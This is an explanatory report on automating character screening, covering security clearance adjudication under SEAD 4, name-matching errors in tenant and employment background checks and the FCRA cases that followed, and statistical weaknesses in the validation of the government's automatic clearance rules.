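# Replacing human vetting with automated decisions in character screening

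## What a vetting officer does and what it means to replace one

Character screening is how employers, landlords, security agencies and immigration authorities judge whether a person is honest, reliable and law-abiding enough for a job, a home, a security clearance or a legal status such as citizenship. People used to do this work. Investigators collected records and talked to neighbors, interviewers questioned the applicant, and an officer read the file and decided. Software now does part of the work, and sometimes all of it, from searching court records to computing a score meant to predict how someone will behave.

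A vetting officer is a trained person who gathers or weighs evidence about an applicant's character and is accountable for the result. Adjudication is the step where someone weighs the evidence and clears or refuses the applicant. Derogatory information is anything in the file that might count against the applicant, such as an arrest, a debt or a false statement.

The US security clearance process, which determines who may see classified information, is a good model of human vetting. The government publishes its criteria, has different people gather the evidence and make the decision, and posts decisions from contested cases online. More than four million people hold clearances, and a Top Secret clearance takes over 200 days to grant, 80 percent longer than the government's goal, according to testimony from Congress's audit office in the Subcommittee on Government Operations' *Hearing Wrap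 Up* of February 2026. These delays create much of the pressure to automate.

### From questionnaire to re-check

To apply for a clearance, a person needs a government agency or a contractor to sponsor them for a particular post. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes up to six steps after that: a conditional job offer, a questionnaire, an initial screening, a background investigation, adjudication, and continuing checks for as long as the person stays in the job.

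The questionnaire covers foreign contacts, drug use, police records, money and many other subjects. After the applicant submits it, along with fingerprints where the post requires them, the agency runs a first round of database checks on credit, identity, citizenship and law enforcement records. Some agencies issue an interim clearance at this point, which they can withdraw at any time.

Then an investigator takes the case, usually one from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that conducts more than 95 percent of these investigations. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, the investigator may seek information from police, courts, employers, schools and creditors, and may contact the applicant's friends, co-workers, landlords, family and neighbors. These people confirm where the applicant lived, worked or studied and answer questions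 about the applicant's conduct. If a neighbor says something damaging, the investigator will want to know who else could confirm it.

An investigator may also interview the applicant to verify, expand or clarify the answers on the form. This is not standard at the Secret level, but an investigator writing for ClearanceJobs, a site for cleared workers, reports doing such interviews "all the time" because a number of things can trigger one. Interviews can take place in ordinary settings. DCSA described the working day of a field agent in Virginia who had scheduled two in-depth interviews in a public library and a third at a contractor's site.

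Investigators compile a file for an adjudicator, who makes the decision. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, stress that applicants do not pass or fail the interview, and that the investigator records mitigating facts alongside the concerns. *For Administrators*, a page for staff at the National Institutes of Health, lists the contents of one such file: the questionnaire, the report of the applicant's interview, the FBI fingerprint result, employment and police records, a credit report, and the interviews with other people.

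*All DOD personnel now receive continuous security vetting* (Vergun, 2021) reports that investigators used to re-check people with a Secret clearance every ten years and people with a Top Secret clearance every five. The Pentagon had by then enrolled about 3.6 million people in continuous vetting, which replaces those reinvestigations with automated checks in seven categories: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and agency-specific information. In May 2026, DCSA (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for defense contractors' cleared staff and kept only a new questionnaire every five years. Re-checking is therefore already largely automated, and it happens far more often than before. But database checks can only find conduct that someone has entered in a database, and a neighbor's concerns are rarely recorded there.

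### How adjudicators weigh a file

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets clearance policy across the government. Adjudicators work from its *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), better known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4. The directive's thirteen guidelines each cover one area of concern: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology.

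Each of the thirteen guidelines states a concern, then lists conditions that could disqualify someone, then lists conditions that could mitigate the concern. For example, according to *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, credible evidence of a crime can count against an applicant under the criminal conduct guideline even without a conviction, but pressure from someone else to commit the act can count in the applicant's favor.

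The adjudicator does not tick these off and add them up. SEAD 4 calls for an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, which means looking at all the reliable information, past and present, favorable and unfavorable. Nine factors guide the reading of any particular piece of conduct:

- how serious it was
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in
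- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age and maturity at the time
- how far participation was voluntary
- whether the person has changed since
- the motive
- whether it leaves the person open to pressure or blackmail
- how likely it is to happen again

Several of these are facts that a record might hold, such as a date or an age, but somebody usually has to infer motive, knowledge and lasting change.

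An adjudicator can refuse an applicant over a single serious matter, or over several small ones that together suggest bad judgment. Very few facts bar an applicant automatically. A 2017 decision from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, whose judges hear contested cases, describes the guidelines as "not inflexible rules of law". One agency may also accept a risk that another with a different mission would not. However, the adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security, which means against the applicant.

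Suppose an applicant fell seriously ill six years ago, lost four months' pay and let $7,000 of hospital bills go to a collection agency. After returning to work, she agreed to a payment plan, which she finished paying three years ago. Her credit report shows an account in collections, an amount and some dates. Those facts alone give her a problem under Guideline F, which covers finances, because its potentially disqualifying conditions include inability to pay debts and a history of not meeting obligations.

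When the investigator asks what happened, the applicant produces the bills, a letter from her employer and the creditor's receipts. The adjudicator can then consider the mitigating conditions. One covers financial trouble largely beyond the person's control, such as a medical emergency, provided the person acted responsibly under the circumstances. Her payment plan shows that she did. It also meets the separate condition on good-faith repayment, and the age of the debt and its unusual cause make a repeat unlikely. She should therefore get her clearance.

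Someone who lost $7,000 at cards could have much the same credit report, and would have a harder time getting cleared. If the woman in the example had left the debt off her questionnaire, the omission could hurt her more than the debt. The concern would then move from Guideline F to Guideline E, on personal conduct, where the issue is whether she omitted it deliberately.

Real cases are similar. *ISCR Case No. 01-21517* (Heiny, 2003) concerned an applicant who had owed nine creditors $6,500 after medical emergencies and the loss of a job. She had paid six of them in full, was paying a seventh and promised to settle anything she still owed the other two. She had also left the debts off her questionnaire, but the judge found that she had not known about them. He ruled that the financial concern was mitigated. The decision predates SEAD 4, but an adjudicator today would recognize the reasoning.

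### What the officer supplies besides a verdict

The officers in the process above do several things besides deciding yes or no on a file. Software could give the same answers, or better ones, without doing any of these other things, so it would not fully replace an officer.

Vetting officers check that an arrest or judgment in the file belongs to the applicant and not to someone with a similar name. They ask follow-up questions when the form and the records disagree, and the answers can provide evidence that no database holds.

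Vetting officers also supply context, or at least let the applicant supply it. In a clearance case published by the Department of Defense (2017), an applicant had money trouble after a pay cut and a layoff. The government's lawyer pointed out that she had taken her family on Caribbean cruises in 2012 and 2015, implying that she spent irresponsibly. She replied with documents showing that her mother-in-law had paid for both trips. A program comparing her income with her travel would have correctly found the same discrepancy, but it would have had no information about who paid unless someone asked her.

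Judge Heiny's decision also carries his name and gives his reasons. It sets out what the applicant owed, why she fell behind and why he believed her about the questionnaire, so she or the government could see the basis for the result and dispute it. Most clearance cases never reach a judge and produce nothing as detailed. Even in routine cases, though, SEAD 4 makes the adjudicating agency responsible for the final determination, and DCSA's *Adjudications* describes the people who adjudicate for the Defense Department as trained and certified specialists, so a refused applicant has somebody to write to.

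### Five forms of substitution

"AI vetting" can refer to at least five arrangements, and they take away very different amounts of the officer's work.

Some vetting software collects and sorts records but leaves the judgment to a person. Continuous vetting works this way. So would the tools the Pentagon wants for screening the academics it funds, after an inspector general found that it had not sought enough staff to check over 27,000 research awards, which a team of two had been overseeing. Under the rules, co-authoring with a scientist in China is not enough to deny a researcher funding, so someone still has to judge how serious a given tie is. In Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026), David Cattler, who ran DCSA until September 2025, says the tools find patterns in large datasets and analysts assess "context and intent".

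Some vetting software clears applicants who meet a fixed rule, without anyone reading their files, and sends the rest to a person. The government's eAdjudication system handles clean files this way. Other software refuses applicants by rule, as when a landlord's filter rejects anyone with an eviction on record. The programming may be nearly identical, but the mistakes affect different people. The employer or the public bears the risk when software clears the wrong person, while an applicant who is wrongly refused loses the home or the job without having explained anything to anyone.

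Scoring software turns data about a person into a number. EyeDetect, a commercial system that DCSA has tested for vetting, films a subject's eyes during on-screen questions and computes a "credibility score" from pupil and eye movements. According to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*, budget documents reported mixed results from a trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the work continued anyway. The Pentagon's current polygraph project, which budget documents price at $31 million, includes AI "scoring algorithms" and "decision aids", but it is unclear how much AI will remain. Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) reports that DCSA now says the work involves no large language models and no analysis of faces or voices, but that the agency did not address its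 earlier research on deceptive language. A score leads to a decision only once someone has chosen a threshold, the value at which the outcome changes from acceptance to refusal or to a closer look.

Software that recommends goes further and proposes the outcome. In Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026), DCSA's Mark Nehmer describes an ambition close to this, in which AI would make "little tiny decisions" and bring them to a senior analyst as a package of evidence for the conclusion the analyst would have reached anyway. He did not name the systems. Small decisions, such as whether two records concern the same man or whether a debt is worth mentioning, can settle a case before the analyst opens it.

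These categories describe how a product is used in practice, regardless of what the vendor calls it. If an analyst accepts every recommendation, the software decides who is cleared or refused, and the analyst signs off on its decisions.

### Why rare misconduct makes flags unreliable

Any screening process makes two kinds of mistake. It flags or refuses a suitable person, which is a false alarm, or it clears an unsuitable one, which is a miss. Someone holding a flagged file needs to know what share of flagged people are in fact unsuitable, and that depends heavily on how rare unsuitable people are among those screened. Vendors like to quote a different number, the share of unsuitable people that a test catches.

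Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 applicants, or 1 percent, are unsuitable, and that a test catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Unsuitable | Suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people flagged, 900, or about 15 percent, are unsuitable. The other 85 percent are false alarms, even though most people would call the test accurate. This happens because suitable applicants so outnumber unsuitable ones that 5 percent of them is more people than 90 percent of the unsuitable group. If *p* is the share of applicants who are unsuitable, *c* the share of those whom the test catches, and *f* the share of suitable applicants whom it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flags that are right is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

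Catching more unsuitable applicants barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if the test caught all 1,000 of them, only 17 percent of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct at the original catch rate, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.9 percent of suitable applicants, down from 5 percent. If 10 percent of applicants were unsuitable instead of 1 percent, two-thirds of the original test's flags would be correct, so a tool that did well in a trial with many liars can do badly on ordinary applicants.

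The figures here are illustrative, and real ones are hard to find. When ODNI first released its clearance report for fiscal 2019, it blacked out the percentages of denials and revocations, as Aftergood (2021) complained in *Transforming Security Clearance Policy*. Even those percentages would count only the people whom adjudicators turned down, some of whom were presumably false alarms.

The bottom row, which covers the 94,150 people the test passes, looks much better. About one in a thousand of them is unsuitable, compared with one in a hundred before the test. This is a fair argument for letting software clear people, at least where a miss is not catastrophic, but not for letting it refuse them.

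A second check can make a weak flag more reliable if it draws on different evidence. If a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag 810 unsuitable people and about 250 suitable ones among the 5,850. About three in four flags are then correct, but another 90 unsuitable people are missed. An officer can provide that second test by telephoning the applicant and asking about the hospital bills, but probably not by rereading the credit report that set off the flag, because the same gap in the record will distort both checks.

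SEAD 4 requires adjudicators to resolve doubts in favor of national security. An adjudicator who treated every flag as a doubt would therefore refuse 5,850 people to keep out 900. The directive also bars agencies from acting against someone on a polygraph examiner's reading of the charts without other significant information, but this rule doesn't cover any other kind of score.

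## Matching criminal and court records to the right person

Before anyone can weigh a conviction or an eviction, someone has to decide whether it belongs to the applicant. An investigator does this in a clearance case, while a background screening company does it with software for most American jobs and apartments. About 94 percent of employers and 90 percent of landlords run criminal checks on applicants, according to a court brief by the National Consumer Law Center (2026), a nonprofit that litigates and lobbies for consumers. About 85 percent of landlords also buy eviction reports.

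### How software builds a report

The screening company, or a vendor that supplies it, buys criminal and eviction records in bulk from courts, police, prisons and state repositories, often through intermediaries. It may also copy them from court websites with scraping software. It stores the records in a private database. One company, CIC, advertises more than a billion criminal records and response times as short as 1.5 seconds.

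When a landlord or employer orders a report, the applicant supplies identifying details such as a name and birth date. Software compares these with stored records, using criteria the screening company doesn't disclose, and adds any matches to the report. Some companies then verify the matches against the original court records, but others, according to the National Consumer Law Center, have nobody check the results.

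Matching criteria can be loose. In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the tenant screening company RealPage of requiring an exact match on the last name only. The FTC said an applicant named Anthony Jones would match an Antonio or Antoinette Jones born on the same day, because the first names begin with the same three letters. It said he would also match an "A. Jones" with his birth date and, if the middle name was blank, an Anthony Jones born exactly a year later. RealPage settled for $3 million without admitting the allegations.

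One reason to match loosely is that court records contain misspellings, nicknames and blanks, so a program that requires perfect agreement will miss real convictions. Screening companies can also fill in blanks from other sources. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that RentGrow, another tenant screening company, took past addresses and middle names from Accurint, a LexisNexis database, and passed them to its record vendors, who used them to search for the applicant. It also alleges that in numerous instances RentGrow could not have made the match without them. A wrong middle name in Accurint could therefore attach a stranger's record to an applicant who had filled in the form correctly.

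An investigator who found a conviction for an Anthony Jones would pull the court file and compare the middle name, address and any physical description in it with the applicant's. Many clearance applicants also give fingerprints, which distinguish people far better than names do. The investigator can also ask the applicant. HR Dive reported a suit in which a plaintiff named Miller alleged that a proper review would have included looking up the case number in Maryland's public court records.

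### The arithmetic of a common name

Suppose 40,000 people share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, or 18,250 days. That is about 2.2 people per date, so someone with this name can expect about two others to share their full birth date. Looser criteria would match many more people.

| What has to match | Other people who fit |
|---|---|
| Name and full birth date | about 2 |
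| Name and birth date, or the same day one year earlier or later | about 7 |
| Name and year of birth | about 800 |
| Name only | about 40,000 |

Real birth dates are less evenly spread, because names go in and out of fashion. If the same 40,000 people were all born within 20 years, the figure in the top row would rise to between five and six.

A false match can harm an applicant only if the namesake has a criminal record. Suppose one in ten of the 40,000 has one in the database, and the software requires an exact match on name and birth date, which is stricter than RealPage's alleged rules. An applicant with no record would still have about a one in five chance of matching at least one stranger who has one. Among 1,000 applicants with this name, 100 would have records of their own, and about 177 of the other 900 would be matched to someone else's. If the employer relied on that match alone,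 nearly two-thirds of the applicants whose reports showed a record would be wrongly flagged.

For a name that only 400 people share, the chance of picking up a stranger's record falls to about 0.2 percent. A company can therefore have a low error rate overall and a very high one for people called Anthony Jones. This makes RealPage's reply to the FTC hard to assess. RealPage said that the agency had questioned a "minuscule fraction" of its results and that the dispute concerned people with common last names, but it gave no separate figure for them.

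### The duty of accuracy

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs these companies. It covers reports on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" when employers, landlords or lenders use them to decide on an application. Anyone who prepares such a report must "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy".

A company breaks this law only if its report is inaccurate and its procedures are unreasonable. Courts judge whether procedures are reasonable by weighing the potential harm from an error against the burden of preventing it. A misleading presentation can make a report inaccurate even when every item in it is technically true. The duty to use reasonable procedures also applies to resellers, which assemble reports from other companies' data, as the FTC reminded the industry after its case against AppFolio.

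AppFolio sold reports to property managers and relied on a vendor, CoreLogic, to match records to applicants. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020), AppFolio knew little about how CoreLogic did the matching. Their contract included a warning that some criminal records would appear to match an applicant but belong to someone else, and it made AppFolio or its landlord customers responsible for verifying the records before acting against anyone. The government alleged that AppFolio did too little checking and sent out some reports with records for people whose names or birth dates differed from the applicant's, and others that combined the records of several people. A clerk could have caught some of these errors by comparing birth dates.

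AppFolio agreed to pay $4.25 million in a settlement that the FTC announced in December 2020. The company did not admit wrongdoing, as the National Law Review noted, and the allegations were never tested at trial.

The 2026 suit against Checkr, a large screening company, is at an earlier stage. Natasha Davis filed it in federal court in Florida, alleging that Checkr gave a potential employer criminal records that were not hers. She also claims that Checkr knowingly keeps its procedures deficient because reports with more information are more profitable (Top Class Actions, 2026). If she is right about the incentive, it would help explain why a company might tolerate loose matching even after complaints.

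### Errors in the applicant's own records

Software can match a record to the right person but omit the outcome of the case, which is a common fault. When Carmen Arroyo asked to move her disabled son Mikhail into her apartment, her landlord's screening software reported a disqualifying record. The Markup found that the report called it only a "criminal court action". It was a theft charge that a court had dismissed, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening*. A property manager who opened the court file would have seen the dismissal.

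Duplicate entries make a person's record look longer than it is. The same conviction may appear in both county and state databases, and an eviction case may produce one entry when the landlord files it and another when the judge rules. In July 2026 the Department of Justice accused RentGrow of listing such entries as separate cases, often after its vendors had grouped them correctly. One applicant's report showed six numbered records when there were only two.

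Another RentGrow report listed 15 criminal charges, several of them duplicates, and RentGrow told the landlord that the applicant did not meet its criteria. The applicant objected that none of the records were theirs. RentGrow removed all 15, and the decision changed from refusal to acceptance. The complaint does not indicate that anyone had questioned the match before the applicant did.

RentGrow agreed to pay a $2.25 million penalty and accept an order to stop the duplication, without admitting or denying the allegations, as Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.25M settlement with tenant screening company* (2026) explains. A federal court has since entered the order, according to the GRC Report's *RentGrow to Pay $2.25 Million to Resolve Tenant Screening Allegations*.

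RentGrow also faces a 2024 suit in the District of Columbia from the National Association of Consumer Advocates, which claims that the company does not vet the data it buys. According to *NACA v. RentGrow* by EPIC, a privacy group that represents the association, a judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2025. The ruling means only that the claims can go forward.

Screening reports can also include sealed or expunged records if a company bought them before the court acted and still sells the old copies. Up to 46 states let courts seal or erase some criminal records, and at least 22 do the same for some eviction records. The FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused TransUnion's tenant screening business of lacking reasonable procedures to keep sealed eviction records out of its reports. The settlement required $11 million in compensation and a $4 million penalty.

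Courts disagree about whether reporting an expunged record is inaccurate. In *Doe v. InformData*, the plaintiff alleges that a screening company reported criminal records after a Delaware court had expunged them. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the trial judge reasoned that the company could report the records because there was no public record of the expungement, so nobody could verify the inaccuracy. The case was on appeal in July 2026.

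The center answers that a company that looked for the original file would find nothing, and should therefore leave the record out. This seems right, because otherwise expunging a record would remove the evidence the person needs to get it off the report. But the center is an advocate in the case, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau guidance that supported its position is no longer in force.

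### TransUnion v. Ramirez

AppFolio and RentGrow settled before trial. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a jury found for the people TransUnion had mislabeled.

TransUnion, one of the three big credit bureaus, began selling a product called Name Screen shortly after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 (Nixon Peabody, 2021). It compared customers' names with a list, kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), of terrorists and others with whom Americans may not do business. The software checked only first and last names. If they were close enough to a name on the list, it marked the person's credit report as a potential match.

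In 2011 a car dealership in Dublin, California, told Sergio Ramirez that he could not buy a car on credit because he was on a "terrorist list". His name was similar, but not identical, to one on the list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021). He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with false alerts in their files. A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million.

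In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the class could not sue for damages. Under the Constitution, a person needs a concrete injury to sue in federal court, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. During the seven months covered by the lawsuit, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 class members, including Ramirez, to outside businesses. The Court held that being described to a lender as a possible terrorist was a concrete injury. The other 6,332 had no such injury because, as the Constitutional Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Class-Action Suits Under FCRA* explains, their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's internal files.

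Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, found no precedent for treating inaccurate information as an injury if nobody outside the company receives it. The plaintiffs argued that the alerts might have reached a business later. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Court accepted that such a risk can support a request for an order to stop the practice if the harm is imminent and substantial, but these plaintiffs had asked only for money.

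Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* (Barker, 2021) reported that he thought the law had long offered a remedy for misconduct like TransUnion's.

The ruling concerned who may sue, and it did not declare name-only matching reasonable. But the 6,332 had the same false alert as the 1,853, and the difference was that no business had received their reports during those seven months. A person in their position cannot recover damages in federal court for the bad match alone, and may have lost the chance at a job or apartment by the time an employer or landlord has seen it.

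### Would better identifiers solve the problem?

Defenders of automated matching can fairly say that people also cause mismatches. Court clerks mistype names and birth dates, and an investigator who has only a common name and a birth date can confuse two people who share them, just as software can. Software applies its criteria more consistently than a tired clerk does, and a company can choose to make those criteria stricter.

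Lawsuits cannot show how often human or automated matching makes mistakes, because they collect only the failures. The National Consumer Law Center's 2023 survey has a similar limitation, since it asked lawyers, advocates and counselors about errors their clients had experienced. A good study would choose people without regard to complaints and compare their commercial reports with records tied to their fingerprints. HR Dive cites research in the journal *Criminology* that describes matching by name and birth date as imperfect compared with fingerprints. Based on National Consumer Law Center figures, the three largest screening companies and Checkr together produce over 62 million reports a year, so an error rate of just 1 percent would mean more than 620,000 bad reports.

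RealPage blamed the courts, most of which leave Social Security and driver's license numbers out of the records they release. A unique number on both the application and the court record would distinguish the applicant from the 40,000 namesakes, but publishing those numbers would expose people to identity theft. If screening companies instead refused to match any record without one, they would miss many real convictions.

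Stricter rules for some companies can also shift business to others. Under a 2017 settlement with several states, the three big credit bureaus agreed to match a record to a person's credit file only with a Social Security number or birth date. Consumer Finance Monitor (2020) gave this as one reason many small companies, with varying criteria, had come to dominate criminal and eviction searches.

Better identifiers also wouldn't fix errors from sealed records, missing outcomes or duplicates, because in those cases the software already has the right person. Catching those errors requires checking the current court file before the report is sent. A company could still search by machine and check only the applicants with a match, about 277 of the 1,000 in the example above. Software could do some of that checking where courts put their files online. If the file has no middle name, address or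 other detail to tell two people apart, somebody would still have to ask the applicant.

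## Rules that clear applicants without a human reader

Once the records in a file have been matched to the right person, an adjudicator normally reads them and decides whether to clear the applicant. But many files contain nothing against the applicant, and since 2010 the US government has let software clear some of these on its own. The Defense Department developed this software as eAdjudication, and agencies now use it under the name eVetting.

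The software can clear an applicant or send the file to a human adjudicator, but it cannot refuse anyone. A false alarm therefore delays the applicant and creates more work for a government adjudicator.

### Comparing a file with a list

The Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, known as PERSEREC, began developing the rules in 2003. Youpa, Baweja and colleagues (2018), in *Tier 1 and Tier 3 eAdjudication Business Rule Validation*, describe what the software does with an application for Secret-level access:

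1. It checks that the file is machine-readable, has a full name and Social Security number, and contains only the expected kinds of investigative check. The file must also have a seriousness code of G, which the investigating agency gives to cases with no issues.
2. It compares the answers on the applicant's questionnaire with a list of acceptable ones. An applicant who admits to illegal drug use or a recent police record fails here.
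3. It reads a summary of the investigation, which gives a short result code for each check on credit, employment, education and so on. Every mandatory check must be there, and every result must be on the list of permissible values.
4. It searches internal security records for any incident since the investigation began.
5. If nothing has failed, it clears the applicant. One failure at any step sends the file to a person.

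The software never weighs one fact against another. The applicant from the earlier example who fell behind on $7,000 of hospital bills would fail on her credit report, and an adjudicator would then consider her payment plan. Under the original rules, an applicant who misremembered the month of her graduation would also fail. A 17-year-old boy who truthfully answered that he hadn't registered for the draft would fail under those rules too, although the law doesn't require him to register until he turns 18.

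Rules this strict are fairly safe because an adjudicator works from the same investigation and has very little basis for refusing an applicant if it turned up nothing unfavorable. However, the software relies on the seriousness code, which records the investigating agency's judgment of the whole case. If that judgment is too generous, an adjudicator reading the full report might notice, but a program that reads only result codes cannot.

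The Defense Department estimated in 2012 that the first version had saved it nearly $3.2 million, equal to the salaries of about 28 people. DCSA's *e-Adjudication* also claims that automation makes decisions more consistent, and agencies that apply identical rules have more reason to accept each other's decisions.

### Loosening the rules

In *eAdjudication*, Baweja, Morse and colleagues (2020) wanted the software to clear more people. They collected 6,331 Secret-level files that adjudicators had already decided, all but one favorably, and ran them through the existing rules and then through a series of looser ones.

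The existing rules cleared 224 people, or 3.5 percent, and the loosest version cleared 787, or 12.4 percent. No version cleared the single unfavorable file. The researchers also tested 2,694 files from Tier 1, the level for non-sensitive jobs and access cards. The share of these that the software cleared rose from 15.9 to 35.1 percent, again without clearing any unfavorable files.

After the changes, almost nine in ten of the Secret-level applicants whom adjudicators had approved would still have waited for an adjudicator. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the interagency body that runs vetting reform, estimates that automatic clearance gets people to work weeks sooner. It also says that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting process, so a delay can mean that an applicant never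 takes the job. Applicants whose relatives are not US citizens are more likely to wait. In the Secret-level sample, 1,114 files failed a rule that relatives must be citizens, most often because of relatives from Mexico or the Philippines.

Two of the changes accounted for much of the increase in files cleared automatically. One let a file pass when the investigating agency's inquiry to a former employer came back as undeliverable. (The study's tables are inconsistent, and one lists this rule as the education check.) An undeliverable inquiry is weak grounds for sending a file to an adjudicator, who would see only that nobody had replied. But an applicant who invented an employer at a dead address would produce the same result, and an adjudicator could at least order another check.

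The existing rules accepted several other non-answers about employment, including "unable to contact" and "pending". Because the software checks each result against the list of accepted results separately, a file could in principle pass even if no past employer had confirmed anything. A human reader might find so many non-answers odd.

The other change concerned the seriousness code. About 45 percent of the Secret-level files had code E, which the study defines as "other disqualifying issues". Baweja and colleagues noticed that these files tended to fail the same rules as files with code G, and they let the software accept both codes. Another 196 people then passed, about 7 percent of the E group. Despite the label, adjudicators had approved practically all of the E files. They had also approved at least 237 of the 238 files with the code for major issues, but every version of the rules would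 still send those files to a person.

### How much "no misses" proves

To find out how often software misses unsuitable people, researchers need unsuitable people to test it on. The Secret-level sample had one.

If the software would wrongly clear a share *m* of the people whom adjudicators turn down, the chance that it clears none of *n* such people is (1 − *m*)^*n*. When it clears none, the usual 95 percent upper bound on *m* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

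| Unfavorable cases in the sample | Upper bound on the miss rate if there are no misses |
|---|---|
| 1 (Secret-level sample) | 95% |
| 12 (Tier 1 sample) | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The Secret-level result is therefore almost no evidence of how often the software clears unsuitable applicants. Software that wrongly cleared 95 percent of them would still have had a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. The Tier 1 result is stronger evidence, but it is still consistent with the software missing more than one in five unsuitable applicants.

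These cases were also mild. The Secret-level applicant had not yet replied to a statement of reasons, the document in which an agency sets out its concerns, and may have been cleared in the end. Of the twelve in Tier 1, seven received favorable decisions with counseling or a warning, four got access cards after their own agencies reviewed their cases again, and one was denied outright. Baweja and colleagues counted all twelve as unfavorable to make the test stricter, which was reasonable. But if the concern is whether the software would clear someone the government would refuse, the Tier 1 sample too has only one relevant case, and the bound is again 95 percent.

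The cases that the researchers left out matter more. When the Pentagon's central adjudication office can't readily approve a Tier 1 applicant, it returns the case to the agency that requested the investigation. Baweja and colleagues dropped 246 such cases because they could not tell what the outcomes were. Some probably lacked only a document, but as a group they were the most likely to contain derogatory information, and they outnumbered the unfavorable cases in the test twenty to one. The Secret-level sample may have a similar gap because it consisted of recently completed cases, and refusals usually take longer than approvals.

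A bug in the test version made every Tier 1 applicant fail two rules, on drug use and dual citizenship, so the researchers switched those rules off. The remaining rules still produced no misses, which counts in the software's favor.

The apparently stronger result in the 2018 study by Youpa and colleagues depends on a review of disagreements between the software and adjudicators. The study's Tier 1 sample had 100 unfavorable cases and no misses, which would put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 3 percent. However, the software had originally passed a number of files that adjudicators had handed back instead of approving. Central office staff reviewed these disagreements and decided that the adjudicators were wrong in every case because they had mistaken the files for childcare cases, which follow a different procedure.

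That explanation is plausible, and it favors the software, since a program would not make that mistake. But the study describes no similar review of the files where the software and the adjudicators agreed. Rechecking only the cases where the software appears to have missed something can only lower its miss rate. The study's Secret-level samples had no unfavorable cases.

Both studies also define a miss as a disagreement with a human adjudicator. If the adjudicator and the software both cleared someone who had a spotless record but was already selling secrets, the case would count as a success. Neither study tracked how the people who were cleared behaved later.

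Youpa and colleagues recommended testing the rules on applicants whom the government had refused, whatever their seriousness code. This would be the right test, and a few hundred old refusals would be enough to make it informative. Baweja and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't guarantee there will be no misses, and they advise officials to also consider the risk of each rule change directly. Most of the argument for the strict rules already rests on considering the risk directly. That argument is harder to make for a rule that accepts an undeliverable inquiry, because the software then treats missing information as favorable.

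### Making automatic clearance the default

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets vetting policy for federal civilian jobs outside national security. In March 2026, its suitability director, Knouff, told agencies to deploy automatic clearance fully wherever it is available. His memo, *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* (Knouff, 2026), says an agency that declines should base its decision on "demonstrable data" and not on internal preferences. Knouff also reported that 34 agencies had used the system for 102,100 favorable decisions in fiscal 2025.

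This puts the burden of proof on the skeptics. An agency worried that the rules miss unsuitable applicants would need a large sample of them to make its case, and neither PERSEREC study had a satisfactory one. The government may have better unpublished data.

Suppose the software misses 22 percent of unsuitable applicants, the highest rate consistent with the Tier 1 sample, and the 102,100 decisions otherwise resemble that sample under the loosest rules. Then, as a rough estimate, about 0.3 percent of the decisions, or just under 300, would involve people whom an adjudicator would have refused or at least warned. The number is small because unsuitable applicants were rare in the sample. It would be larger if many of the 246 missing cases involved unsuitable applicants, but it could also be close to zero.

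A small audit could narrow this down. After the first version went into use, adjudicators periodically reread a random 1 percent of the files it had cleared, and Youpa and colleagues recommended doing the same with the newer rules. For fiscal 2025, that would mean rereading about 1,000 files. If 0.3 percent of the decisions were wrong, the audit would have roughly a 94 percent chance of finding at least one error. Knouff's memo does not require such audits.

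By the third quarter of fiscal 2026, 39 agencies were using automatic clearance, against a target of 68. The system also covers more kinds of cases than it used to. PERSEREC's researchers had described a tool for clean cases only, but the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) describes new rules for moderate-risk positions of public trust and a system that handles cases with "no or low-risk issues". That wording would fit the looser rules that Baweja and colleagues recommended, but it doesn't show which of them the government adopted.

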